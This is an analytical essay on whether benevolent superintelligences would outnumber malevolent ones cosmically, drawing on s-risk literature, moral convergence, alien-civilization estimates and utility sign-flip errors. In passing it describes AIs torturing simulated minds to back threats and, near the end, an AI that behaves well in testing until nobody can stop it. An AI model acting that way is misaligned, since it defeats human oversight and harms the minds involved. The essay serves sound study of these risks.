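# Would benevolent superintelligences outnumber malevolent ones across the universe?

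## The claim and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, including science and strategy. Most debate about superintelligence concerns the one that humans might build, but a smaller and more speculative literature covers all the superintelligences that might exist. If the universe is very large, or is one of many, other civilizations may have built their own. These AIs might have different goals, so some might care for other minds while others might torture them. A few writers suppose that caring superintelligences would far outnumber cruel ones.

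Alexey Turchin gives the clearest version of this idea in *Back to the Future*, a philosophical paper whose latest references date from 2020. The paper proposes a way for benevolent AIs to rescue the victims of cruel ones, which depends on the benevolent AIs having an enormous lead.

### The claim

Turchin assumes that everything possible exists somewhere in some kind of multiverse, which implies that AIs that torture people exist too. He finds this disturbing whether worlds with such AIs make up 1% or 0.0001% of the total, but he can still hope that benevolent AIs outnumber malevolent ones.

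He argues that only two types of AI matter for suffering: benevolent ones, which take an interest in human wellbeing, and evil ones, which have torturing humans as a goal or subgoal. He leaves out the paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with a pointless goal, because it would kill people for their atoms but would not set out to hurt them. He assumes that evil AIs are "very rare" because they arise from very unlikely mistakes, such as a plus sign turning into a minus in the utility function, the formula by which an AI scores outcomes. He also assumes that building a benevolent AI is a solvable task, and that civilizations solve it in the largest group of worlds. Under these assumptions, benevolent AIs could have a million times more computation than evil ones.

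Turchin means "largest" in comparison with the worlds that evil AIs control. He sets aside the worlds in which an AI exterminates humanity painlessly, so his claim could be true even if those were the great majority of all worlds.

He presents all of this as assumption and gives no derivation for the figure of a million. Besides the flipped sign, he offers only a doubt that blackmail works between AIs that cannot meet, and a short argument from the fact that most people are not now in agony. He writes in the paper's abstract that benevolent AIs "need to outnumber all possible evil AIs by orders of magnitude" for the rescue to succeed. This is a condition for the plan, though readers could mistake it for a forecast.

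The plan needs the lead because it depends on how many copies of a victim's mind each side computes. Benevolent AIs would compute so many relieved continuations of each victim's mind that the victim should expect to become one of them, but an evil AI could respond by computing more suffering copies. Turchin reasons that any single benevolent AI would have about the same resources as any single evil one, since the size of the observable universe limits both. The benevolent side therefore needs more members to share the work, which is vast because an AI that cannot know who is suffering elsewhere has to cover every mind that might be. He allows one alternative, that evil AIs fail to cooperate, perhaps because they are evil for different reasons. Otherwise, with equal resources per AI, a million times the computation requires a million benevolent AIs for every evil one.

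### Suffering risks and three kinds of AI

The harm Turchin hopes to cure is called suffering risk, or s-risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define it as a risk whose bad outcome would bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, counts s-risks as existential risks, along with human extinction. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, uses an older wording, suffering "in cosmically significant amounts".

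The two definitions pick out much the same scenarios on Earth, but they may pick out different ones in a very large universe. If a malevolent AI filled one galaxy with torture, the suffering would be many times greater than all the suffering in Earth's history, yet it might be a negligible share of everything that happens in the cosmos. People who say that rare malevolent AIs are nothing to worry about are probably thinking of that share, while people who still worry are thinking of the number of victims, which happy minds elsewhere do not reduce.

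An s-risk does not require a wish to hurt. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, separates agential s-risks, in which an agent intends the harm, from incidental ones, in which suffering is a by-product of an efficient way to do something else. He adds natural s-risks, in which suffering arises without any powerful agent, as it does among wild animals. His types sort outcomes by their cause. A count of AIs has to sort them by their goals, for which three terms will do:

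- A *benevolent AI* is a superintelligence that values the wellbeing of other minds for its own sake.
- A *malevolent AI* is a superintelligence that causes suffering on purpose, as a final goal or as a means such as a threat.
- An *indifferent AI* is a superintelligence whose goals give no weight to other minds, and which may harm them as a side effect.

"Malevolent" corresponds to what Turchin calls evil, except that his definition mentions only humans. In a universe with many civilizations, most minds would presumably not be human.

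Other writers use these terms differently. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) attributes the danger of superintelligence to indifference rather than malevolence, and compares this indifference to that of humans towards the welfare of less intelligent species. *Godseed* (2014) uses a much broader definition of malevolence, and includes indifference to another's suffering or death in its list of malevolent acts. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, similarly classes harm from indifference to other groups as an agential s-risk, alongside harm from hatred. The choice of definition can reverse the result of a count, as we will see from the numbers below.

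### Hard cases

A torturer and a paperclip maximizer are easy to classify. Other AIs fit the definitions less well.

An AI could be kind only to its makers. Sotala and Gloor describe one version, a superintelligence whose programmers taught it to care only about humans, or only about minds sufficiently like theirs. Such an AI could ignore the suffering of its own worker programs and of the minds in its simulations. Its makers would call it benevolent, but it would be indifferent to everyone else, which in a universe of many species means nearly all minds. For a claim about the whole universe, it seems right to class this AI as indifferent. Turchin's wording would class it as benevolent if its makers were human, so some of the AIs he counts as benevolent could be running large numbers of miserable minds.

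An AI that punishes wrongdoers can meet the definitions of both benevolent and malevolent, since it may cherish the innocent while deliberately making the guilty suffer. DiGiovanni notes that people commonly think violators of basic norms deserve to suffer beyond what deterrence or rehabilitation requires. Because this sentiment recurs throughout history, he thinks it may be more than a fluke. Under the definition above, deliberately causing suffering makes an AI malevolent whatever its motive. That would absurdly include a superintelligence that occasionally imposed a short prison sentence, so a sensible repair is to count only severe suffering on the scale of an s-risk.

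Even with the threshold, the punisher weakens the claim. If evolved species often pass their desire for retribution on to their AIs, malevolent AIs do not depend on freak accidents like a flipped sign, and "very rare" becomes harder to defend.

The definition above also counts an AI as malevolent if it tortures only to back up a threat. This is what Turchin means by torture as a subgoal. A paperclip maximizer, for example, might hurt simulated people until a benevolent AI hands over its resources. The case is awkward because this AI has the same final goal as a paperclip maximizer that tortures no one. A paperclip maximizer alone in its region has nobody to threaten, but once a benevolent AI comes within reach, torture can help it get that AI's resources. So whether an AI counts as malevolent may depend on its neighbours as well as its goals.

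DiGiovanni argues that AIs in conflict could create suffering as a tactic even if none of them values harm for itself. Turchin answers that such blackmail most likely works only when both AIs are in the same physical world. That may well be right, but then the number of malevolent AIs depends on how often superintelligences meet.

Some people value undisturbed nature for its own sake, and an AI might too. It would then leave wild animals to hunger, disease and predators, on Earth and on any other planet that has them. It would not cause their suffering, so it would not be malevolent. If it gave their wellbeing some weight, but naturalness more, it would meet the definition of benevolence. Baumann would call the suffering of animals that already live on many planets a natural s-risk, and the suffering caused by a civilization that terraforms planets and brings wildlife to them an incidental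 one. An AI that values nature could allow the first or take part in the second.

Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that aims at the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. Suppose it takes literally the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in colonizing space loses 10^14 potential lives. It might then build its colonizing robots with components that suffer, if painless ones would take longer to design. This AI is benevolent by any reasonable definition, and it hurries because it cares about future minds. "Benevolent" describes an AI's values and doesn't guarantee that the AI will cause little suffering.

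### Three meanings of "outnumber"

The claim at issue is that benevolent superintelligences outnumber malevolent ones, which is weaker than the claim that most superintelligences are benevolent. If 900 of 1,000 superintelligences were indifferent, 99 benevolent and 1 malevolent, the benevolent ones would outnumber the malevolent one 99 to 1 but make up less than a tenth of the total. The claim also depends on how the terms are defined. *Godseed* counts indifference to suffering as malevolence, and under that definition the malevolent ones in this example would outnumber the benevolent ones 901 to 99.

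The word "outnumber" can also refer to the number of AIs, the resources they control, or the number of observer-moments they bring about. An observer-moment, the unit of counting in some arguments, is a brief stretch of one mind's experience. Turchin shifts between quantities with little warning, from the share of worlds to the share of computation and later to "measure", the weight that a region, a branch of the multiverse or an observer-moment carries when plain counting does not settle its share.

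His assumption of equal resources lets him move from counting AIs to comparing their computation. Without it, the two measures can differ greatly. If the single malevolent AI had 100 times the resources of each benevolent one, it would command more than all 99 together. For a 99-to-1 lead in numbers to become a million-fold lead in computation, each benevolent AI would need about 10,000 times the resources of the malevolent one.

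Superintelligences with a given set of values might not hold resources in proportion to their numbers. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld considers AIs that manipulate other AIs by tampering with those AIs' beliefs about their likely surroundings. He suggests that if this works, "mean" value systems that are willing to do it will hold more resources than one would otherwise expect. This counts against the claim, but only weakly, because he offers it as a guess in a young field.

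More resources don't necessarily mean more experience either. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, but whether it does depends on how its owner uses it. Suppose that all 1,000 AIs have equal resources. The malevolent one uses all of its resources to run minds in torment, while each benevolent one uses one percent to run happy minds and the rest for other projects. If every mind takes the same resources to run, the 99 benevolent AIs together produce 0.99 units of happy experience against 1 unit of torment, even though they outnumber the malevolent AI 99 to 1.

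The indifferent AIs also belong in this sum. If each devotes a thousandth of its resources to workers that suffer, the 900 together add 0.9 units of suffering, nearly as much as the torturer. At one percent each, they add 9. Turchin excludes them because a paperclip maximizer would merely kill. But Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence might build its subordinate programs with a capacity for pain, if pain were the most efficient way to make them work. How likely this is depends on how simple a system can be and still suffer, which is an open question. If simple systems can suffer, the AIs Turchin excludes could cause most of the suffering.

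Bostrom (2024) also discusses the choice of unit in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft about norms that superintelligences across the cosmos might share. He lists ways to divide influence among civilizations: one vote per civilization, per joule of free energy or per elementary computing operation, or more votes for the more powerful. He warns against insisting on whichever scheme appeals to us. Bostrom is discussing fairness, not counting, but anyone who says that one kind of AI outnumbers another has also chosen a unit, usually without saying so.

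### The premises

Taken apart, the claim needs five premises:

1. Many superintelligences exist.
2. Cruelty is a rarer goal among them than benevolence.
3. Benevolent AIs spread at least as far as malevolent ones.
4. The goals of these AIs persist.
5. One can count the two kinds and compare them.

Bostrom gives several independent grounds for thinking that many superintelligences exist. If space is homogeneous, simply connected, and either flat or open, it is infinite and contains infinitely many extremely advanced civilizations. Some theories of cosmic inflation, the very rapid early expansion of space, predict a vast or infinite number of other universes. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics would add branches with still more civilizations, though he cautions that those branches may mostly carry little weight. We might also live in a simulation, in which case somebody runs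 it. He is far less confident about the part of the universe we can observe, where he thinks other civilizations are possible but arguably not likely, so the premise is strongest for AIs that we will never meet.

The claim depends mostly on the premise about cruelty, and the rarity of malevolence among possible goals is not enough to support that premise. DiGiovanni observes that most of the goals an agent could have are indifferent to suffering. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) reports a similar suggestion, that only a small subset of AIs are strictly malevolent, so humanity might get a neutral or beneficial one by luck. (The paper rejects this as a gamble with civilization.) But if most possible goals ignore other minds, benevolence is rare among them too. The claim is about the ratio of benevolent to malevolent superintelligences, and the rarity of both does not determine that ratio.

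Any estimate of whether benevolent superintelligences outnumber malevolent ones has to be based on how civilizations actually make their AIs. Oesterheld names two factors, the creators' values and what is technically feasible. He expects some civilizations to fail to give an AI the values they intend, or to settle for an approximation, and he thinks it is hard to know how the results will differ from the values of evolved beings. Bostrom adds that, for all we know, almost all such failures, in every civilization, lead to AIs that are misaligned in the same direction. If so, the errors would not average out across the universe, even with a large number of civilizations.

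The premise about spread is needed to infer that if benevolent AIs are more numerous, they will also control more resources. It could be false even if cruelty is a rare goal, because ruthless AIs might expand faster or use fewer resources on other projects. The premise about persistence is needed because an AI that starts out benevolent may not stay that way. DiGiovanni gives the usual reason to expect stability, which is that an AI judges plans by its present goals, so it will tend to make sure that its later versions and successors pursue them too. The outcome would be value lock-in, where the goals that govern a civilization or AI stop changing for a very long time. Lock-in would also preserve malevolent goals, so it supports the claim only if benevolent AIs already outnumber malevolent ones when it happens.

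If there are infinitely many benevolent AIs and infinitely many malevolent ones, "more" has no obvious meaning, and a statement about proportions needs a rule for assigning shares.

Even if all five premises hold, a benevolent majority would not guarantee a good universe. Sotala and Gloor distinguish an astronomical suffering outcome, in which a fraction of the population suffers hellishly and this alone outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history, from a net suffering outcome, in which mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time. They call a net suffering outcome pan-generational if unhappy lives are the majority among everyone who will ever live. A universe with 99 benevolent superintelligences for every malevolent one could easily contain astronomical suffering. Whether it avoids the two net outcomes depends on how many lives are mostly happy or unhappy, which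 the number of superintelligences of each kind does not determine.

Sotala and Gloor report an argument by Carl Shulman that would bridge the gap. Suppose civilizations spend a nontrivial part of their resources on matter arranged to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. These optimized states could account for most of the total happiness and suffering, in which case even a weak bias towards benevolence, far short of a million-fold lead, would be enough to make happiness exceed suffering. The argument assumes that a given amount of energy can produce as much pleasure as suffering. It also assumes that a surplus of happiness can compensate for torture, but some of the moral views that Sotala and Gloor survey hold that no amount of happiness can.

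## Whether civilizations aim at good more often than at harm

Nobody has observed another civilization or its AI, so any argument about what superintelligences want has to start from their builders. Writers who expect benevolence to be the more common goal cite the builders' motives, the effects of moral reflection, the tendency of violent societies to die out early, and the builders' skill at giving an AI the aims they intend. Most of these arguments support the view that benevolence is more common, but how much more common is much less clear. Turchin's rescue plan may need a ratio of about a million to one.

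### Motives

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people often do good for its own sake but seldom do harm for its own sake. Slave owners wanted cheap labour, and companies that keep hens in cages want cheap eggs. Neither would pay extra to make their victims suffer more. If other civilizations resemble ours in this respect, many will set out to create good things on a large scale, and very few will set out to create bad ones.

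The asymmetry should matter even more for superintelligences, because they could create the optimized states in Shulman's argument. An AI that wants happiness has a reason to create the happiest states possible, but an AI that merely tolerates suffering has no reason to make it as intense as possible. So even if suffering is a common side effect, extreme happiness could still be more common than extreme suffering.

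Sadism is the obvious counterexample. Some people enjoy hurting others, so evolution can produce this desire, and presumably it could do so on other planets. Sadism seems to be rare as a dominant motive, but even a rare motive could rule out a million-to-one lead for benevolent AIs. Suppose one person in 1,000 would torture others for fun if given total control, and a single person decides the AI's goals in one civilization in ten. Then about one civilization in 10,000 would produce a malevolent AI in this way alone, so benevolent AIs could not lead by more than about 10,000 to 1. Both numbers are invented, but neither is extreme, and they don't account for the possibility that cruel people are better than average at seizing power.

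Revenge and punishment are a bigger problem because, as DiGiovanni noted, the desire for them is so common. MacAskill's asymmetry could mean that people seldom pursue what they themselves consider bad. That is surely true, but it doesn't rule out torture by people who consider it just. The claim about superintelligences depends on people seldom pursuing *suffering*, which is less certain. Several major religions have taught that some sinners deserve eternal torment, and many believers have regarded this as part of a good universe. A civilization that built an AI to inflict such punishment would be pursuing what it considered good.

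Wealth might reduce the danger, as Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI. They expect society's decision-makers after that transition to be millions or even billions of times richer than we are. Most selfish wants run out as people get richer, but there is always someone else to help, so even people who care only a little about others might end up spending most of their resources on altruism. The desire for revenge seems to run out too, since someone who owned a galaxy could take revenge on all their enemies and still have nearly all of it left.

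Moorhouse and MacAskill don't put much weight on the argument. Some selfish wants have no limit, such as the desire to own more galaxies as collector's items or to have more shrines to oneself. Billionaires give away roughly $50 billion a year, about 6% of the $800 billion that their wealth of around $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. Punishment could also use resources without limit, since a sentence can be eternal and a society that keeps creating people will presumably consider some of them sinners.

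MacAskill's asymmetry also leaves out threats, which don't require a desire to be cruel. In one of the Forethought examples, Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, and the threat works only because Bob cares about the animals. AIs that torture to back up a threat count as malevolent, so there could be more malevolent AIs than civilizations with cruel desires.

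### Moral convergence

The builders' original motives would matter less if reflection led everyone to the same values. A vengeful species might consult superintelligent advisers, learn that revenge is wrong, and change its plans for its AI. In the strongest form of this, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "widespread, accurate, and motivational" convergence, most people with power come to understand correctly what makes the future good, and this moves them to pursue it. They have to want whatever is actually good, so that they would change course if they learned that something else was better. A surprising number of people who read drafts of their essay believed in this kind of convergence, and thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future.

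Moorhouse and MacAskill think lasting agreement about what is good is unlikely. People today agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement could disappear once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly. A life designed for maximum pleasure, for instance, might look nothing like a life designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after the US government had pressed the church to give it up.

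People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. In a footnote, *Convergence and Compromise* models moral views as points that drift at random across a plane from a common origin. The expected distance between two views is √2 times the expected distance of each from the origin, and both distances grow with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave two people ten times as far apart on average. The model assumes that views drift and don't respond to good arguments, which an optimist would dispute. But it shows that agreement among people who have barely started to reflect is weak evidence that they will agree later.

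Past moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy, is weaker evidence that civilizations aim at good than it might seem. We judge earlier values by our own, so we should expect history to appear to have moved in the right direction. Much of the progress also depended on mistreated groups that could protest and persuade. Chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds that never complain. Most victims of an alien superintelligence would also be unable to protest or persuade.

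The main argument covers two possibilities. If objective moral truths exist, they are probably so strange that many people would avoid learning them, or would learn them and not be moved. If no such truths exist, nothing makes different people reach the same conclusions when they reflect. Even two hedonists would need to agree on which physical structures produce pleasure most efficiently and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best.

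MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, counts a future as mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. In their essay on convergence, he and Moorhouse estimate the future's expected value but not the probability that it will be mostly great. They put the expected value at 5–10% of the best feasible value if humanity survives and keeps control of its future. MacAskill's estimate in 2022 was less than 1%. If no future could be worse than nothing, the new estimate would imply that the probability of a mostly great future is at most 10–20%, because a probability *p* of getting at least half the maximum adds at least *p*/2 to the average. The limit is looser if some futures have negative value. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill thinks the expected value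 is comfortably above 1%, at least setting s-risks aside, which he calls "a big caveat".

These low numbers weaken the claim about superintelligences less than one might expect. Two AIs can both be benevolent even if they disagree about which experiences are best, and each could create a future that falls far short of the best by the other's standards. A civilization doesn't need to find the exact moral truth to build an AI that values wellbeing. But if convergence is unlikely, we can't rely on reflection to reform civilizations that start out cruel.

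The orthogonality thesis gives another reason not to assume that an AI will be kind because it is intelligent. Bostrom, who named the thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could understand every argument against cruelty and stay cruel, much as a person can accept the arguments for giving to charity and give nothing. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, so it does not imply that cruel superintelligences are common.

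In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon describes a talk in which Joshua Fox made a similar case. Fox separates instrumental benevolence, which people show because others can monitor, punish and reward them, from axiomatic benevolence, which belongs to an agent's basic goals. Humans may be unable to monitor or punish a superintelligence, and most complex goals call for arrangements of atoms in which humans could not survive. Cannon agrees that engineers should not count on benevolence to emerge by itself. But he points out that people and even existing programs balance competing goals according to context, and he doubts that anything too inflexible to do this would be superintelligent. This is a weak reply to the orthogonality thesis, because an agent can be flexible about its subgoals while its final goal stays fixed, as when a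 chess program switches between attacking and defending but always plays to win.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider whether aliens and AIs would converge on the same values as humans. They think two outcomes are more likely than convergence among humans alone: almost nobody converges, or many humans, aliens and AIs do because something about the world itself draws different minds towards the same values. Shared human preferences, they argue, are too vague to guide everyone to one narrow target, which makes the common view that only humans would converge under good conditions less plausible than it sounds. If almost nobody converges, a species' original motives would decide nearly everything, whereas malevolent superintelligences might be very rare everywhere if convergence is broad.

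### Survival

Even if many species start out violent, they may not last long enough to build a superintelligence. Carl Sagan and William Newman made a similar argument in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). A species that settles disputes by force and then invents weapons of mass destruction will probably destroy itself with them before it can spread through the galaxy. The survivors will have learned to control their aggression, which should prepare them to live peacefully alongside others.

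A filter of this kind multiplies the existing ratio. Suppose that peaceful and violent species are equally common at first, and that half of the peaceful ones survive but only one in twenty of the violent ones. The peaceful survivors will then outnumber the violent ones 10 to 1. For a lead of a million to one, violent species would have to be a million times less likely to survive than peaceful ones. That seems implausible, since a violent species could survive by luck, or because one empire conquered all the others before anyone invented the worst weapons.

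Cannon uses a version of this filter in his New God Argument, which tries to show that people who trust in humanity's superhuman future should also have faith in God. *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, a journal article about it, divides the argument into an assumption of faith, a step about compassion, a step about creation and a conclusion about God. Cannon (2015), in *New God Argument Version 3.1*, sets out the assumption and the compassion step roughly like this:

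1. Humanity will not become extinct before it evolves into superintelligent posthumanity.
2. Either humanity probably will become extinct first, or posthumanity probably would not have more destructive capacity than humanity, or posthumanity probably would be more compassionate than we are.
3. Posthumanity probably would have more destructive capacity.
4. Therefore, posthumanity probably would be more compassionate than we are.

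The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which amounts to saying that a species cannot keep gaining destructive power and survive unless it also becomes more compassionate. Cannon takes the first premise on trust and acknowledges in *New God Argument Version 4.0* (2026) that the argument does not prove that God exists. This reliance on trust matters less for counting superintelligences, because the count includes only civilizations that survived to build one.

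The meaning of "compassionate" is a more serious problem. In *New God Argument (Version 3.3)*, Cannon (2016) defines compassion as "capacity to refrain from thwarting or to assist with achieving goals". A species that leaves its neighbours alone has that capacity. So does a sufficiently powerful torturer, since it could use the same power to help people. A benevolent AI has to value the wellbeing of others, which the definition doesn't require.

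Cannon himself identified another gap. *New God Argument Version 3.2* (Cannon, 2015) added the word "decentralized" to the premise about destructive capacity because highly centralized power might in theory grow without requiring more cooperation or compassion. Cannon considers this unlikely, but it could easily be the normal case for superintelligences. If one AI or one government controls all the weapons on a planet, it has no rival to fight and can survive whether or not it cares about anyone else.

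Human history also suggests that survival requires order among those who can retaliate but doesn't require kindness to those who can't. The nuclear powers have avoided destroying one another for about eight decades, largely through fear. Over the long run, the treatment of animals has become much worse on the whole. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, as Forethought points out, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year. When Fox used humanity's treatment of horses to show the limits of instrumental benevolence, Cannon replied that the animal rights movement was gaining influence. So far, the movement has not stopped the number of animals slaughtered from rising.

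Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that kindness to outsiders may be uncommon among aliens. In a 2022 essay that Rob Bensinger expanded from his draft, he attributes human kindness to outsiders to an unusual mix of evolutionary conditions. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families, could not calculate exactly how much each interaction would benefit them, and advanced too quickly for natural selection to narrow their concern again. A species with a different history might be loyal to its own members and care about nobody else. Soares tentatively guesses that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly and kill us if we were weaker, while a smaller fraction would be friendly.

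### Giving an AI the intended aims

Whatever a civilization's goals are, it still has to build an AI that pursues them. Soares makes what he calls a wild guess that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what its builders would ideally want. He is more pessimistic about humans, but supposes that many species are smarter or better coordinated than we are by the time they reach our level of technology. A species with a hive mind, for instance, would not need to rush. He admits he has little argument for the figure beyond a sense that the problem is hard but not extremely hard.

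The hive mind is a problem for the view that most superintelligences would be benevolent. It would be good at avoiding civil war and at building the AI it wanted, and it could do both without caring about outsiders. If such species succeed most often, many of the AIs that do what their builders want will be kind only to their builders.

Soares also estimates what would happen to our part of the universe if humans never built a superintelligence. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would take it over, a 30% chance that a misaligned alien AI would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep it. Bensinger rounded the resulting odds for different outcomes, which can be grouped as follows:

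| Outcome | Parts out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Utopia, or at least "pretty good" | 13 |
| "Meh", with or without conscious minds | 19 |
| Weak dystopia, worse than an empty universe | 1 |
| Strong dystopia | about 0 |

Soares thinks that a good outcome is 13 times as likely as a bad one, and that an outcome of little value is more likely than either. He stresses that the numbers are rough and unstable. He also sorts outcomes by their value rather than by whether an AI meant well, and his numbers include the chance that humans stay in charge.

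These odds depend heavily on his view of consciousness. He thinks it plausible that most advanced aliens have no conscious experience, and that almost no misaligned AIs would have any. Minds without experience can't suffer, which helps explain why he expects so few dystopias. He expects both the best and the worst outcomes to come from conscious aliens, because a species more like us is more likely to produce the things we care about or their opposites. If consciousness is common, we should expect more of both extremes than he does.

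Failures of alignment don't necessarily reduce the lead of benevolent AIs, since cruel builders can fail too. Suppose that, out of a million civilizations, 600,000 try to build an AI that cares about everyone, 1,000 try to build a cruel one, and the rest want an AI that serves only themselves. If two-thirds of each group succeed, there will be 400,000 benevolent AIs and about 667 malevolent ones, the same 600 to 1 ratio as between the two groups of builders. Failures reduce this lead only if they sometimes produce malevolence by accident. If one failure in 1,000 does so, and none produces benevolence, the 333,333 failures add about 333 malevolent AIs and the lead falls to 400 to 1.

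### Failures that resemble one another

That calculation assumes that failures are independent, which would be a mistake if Bostrom is right that failures everywhere might go in the same direction. This could happen if, for example, every civilization discovers the same easy way to build an AI and that method has a characteristic flaw.

If the failures are independent, the number that produce malevolent AIs will almost certainly be close to 333. There is roughly a 95% chance that it falls between about 297 and 370, which would put the lead of benevolent AIs between about 385 and 415 to 1. Suppose instead that all the failures share a single cause, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the AIs malevolent. Then there is a 99.9% chance that none of the failures produces a malevolent AI and the lead is 600 to 1, and a 0.1% chance that all of them do and the lead is only 1.2 to 1. The expected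 number of malevolent AIs is the same as before, but having a million civilizations no longer makes the ratio predictable, because the failures all turn out the same way.

Most cases would fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians describe the resemblance by a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 for independent events and 1 for events that always turn out alike. If every pair among *N* civilizations has the same correlation, the share of failures that are malevolent is only as predictable as it would be with

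*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent civilizations. As *N* grows, this number approaches 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.1, even infinitely many civilizations would make the share no more predictable than ten independent ones would.

Soares draws a similar distinction when he discusses consciousness. He is about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of a large random batch of superintelligences would be conscious. He expects almost none, rather than one every so often, unless his theory of consciousness is mistaken, in which case there might be many. He compares this to the speed of light. The chance that something can exceed it is probably greater than one in a billion, but you shouldn't expect one of a billion thrown baseballs to do it.

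If civilizations fail for a shared reason, that mostly supports the claim that benevolent superintelligences outnumber malevolent ones, since the most likely shared outcome is probably indifference. But anyone who is confident that the ratio is a million to one has to be very confident about the shared cause too. The same is true of moral convergence. If aliens and AIs either mostly converge on good values or hardly converge at all, we can't learn which from the number of civilizations.

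### Caballero's estimate

Alberto Caballero, then a doctoral student in conflict resolution, tried to estimate the number of hostile civilizations in our galaxy in *Estimating the Prevalence of Malicious Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (2022). He had no data on aliens, so he estimated how likely humans would be to invade an inhabited planet if they could reach one. He found that 51 of 195 countries had invaded another country between 1915 and 2022. He weighted each country by its share of global military spending, averaged over all countries, and got a probability of 0.028% for humanity today.

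Humans can't yet travel to other stars, so Caballero extended the estimate to when he expects they could. He calculated from the growth of energy consumption that this would take 259 years. He assumed that the frequency of invasions would keep falling by 1.15% a year, as it had over the previous 50 years, which reduces the probability to 0.0014%. He then multiplied this by 15,785, an earlier estimate of the number of civilizations in the Milky Way, and got 0.22 malicious civilizations capable of interstellar travel. Today's probability gives about 4.4 civilizations that are as hostile as we are but can't reach anyone. Caballero concluded that if we sent a message to another planet, an invasion in response would be about a hundred times less likely than a collision with a planet-killing asteroid.

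Taken at face value, a probability of 0.0014% means that peaceful civilizations outnumber malicious ones by about 70,000 to 1. But the figure depends heavily on Caballero's method. If he had simply used the 26% of countries that invaded another, he would have got over 4,000 malicious civilizations. His assumption that invasions will keep declining reduces the final number by a factor of 20, and it extends a 50-year trend over more than 250 years.

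Human invasions are also a poor guide to interstellar ones. Countries mostly invade to take territory, control resources or remove a threat, and none of these motives applies straightforwardly to a planet many light years away. Even a perfect estimate for humans would describe only one species. Multiplying it by 15,785 assumes that other civilizations are equally likely to be hostile, although their evolution, politics and technology might be very different from ours.

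Invasion also differs from malevolence. A civilization that invaded a planet for its minerals without caring whether the inhabitants suffered would be indifferent, not malevolent. Another might use its computers to torture trillions of simulated minds without ever leaving its star system, and Caballero would have counted it as peaceful.

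## How a malevolent superintelligence could arise

A peaceful civilization could still build a malevolent AI by accident, for example through a flipped sign in the AI's code. Turchin had this kind of error in mind when he called evil AIs "very rare". But training could also give an AI a cruel character that nobody asked for, a sadistic ruler could order a cruel AI, and competition between AIs could reward cruelty. If any one of these happens often, malevolent AIs are not very rare.

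### Sign errors

The builders who come closest to making a benevolent AI also come closest to making the worst malevolent one, because the two can differ by a single sign. Suppose a civilization writes down exactly what makes the future good, as a function *V* that scores every possible outcome. An AI that maximizes *V* would be benevolent. With one sign reversed, the same AI would seek the outcome with the lowest score. That would presumably be a universe full of minds in agony, since an empty universe would be less bad.

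In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a rule for designers from this observation. He calls a risk hyperexistential if its outcome is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that designers should keep an AI's design far from any design that would produce such an outcome, so that no simple mistake can turn one into the other.

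Yudkowsky thinks a decoy would fail to protect against a reversed sign in an AI's utility function. The decoy would be a term that makes some harmless event the worst thing that can happen, such as the appearance of a certain meaningless code on a piece of paper. If a cosmic ray then reversed the sign, the AI would fill the universe with those pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But before any reversal, the AI would want to prevent the event, and it might realize that the event would only ever happen because its utility function singles it out. It would then leave the decoy out of its successor's utility function, and reversing the sign in the successor would again lead to torture.

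He prefers to leave the dangerous information out. An early AI would do limited tasks and avoid every side effect its operators had not approved, so it would not need a description of fates worse than death. A reversed sign might still make it destroy the world, but it would have no way to pick out torture as a target. If people train the AI on labelled examples, they can give death and everything worse the same "bad" label.

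This makes early AIs safer, but an AI with no representation of wellbeing can't value it. A civilization that wants a benevolent superintelligence must eventually build an AI that knows what is good for other minds, and a reversal then becomes possible. If a share *p* of these AIs end up reversed, benevolent AIs can't outnumber malevolent ones by more than (1 − *p*)/*p* to 1. A ratio of a million to one requires *p* to be about one in a million or less.

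Nobody has data on *p*. It could be much smaller than that, because a superintelligence could keep many copies of its goals and compare them, and because an AI that does the opposite of what its builders want will usually fail its first tests. The worrying errors happen after testing, or in an AI clever enough to behave well until nobody can stop it. Reversals of cruel AIs would not make up for these errors, because an AI that was meant to maximize suffering but minimizes it instead could kill everyone.

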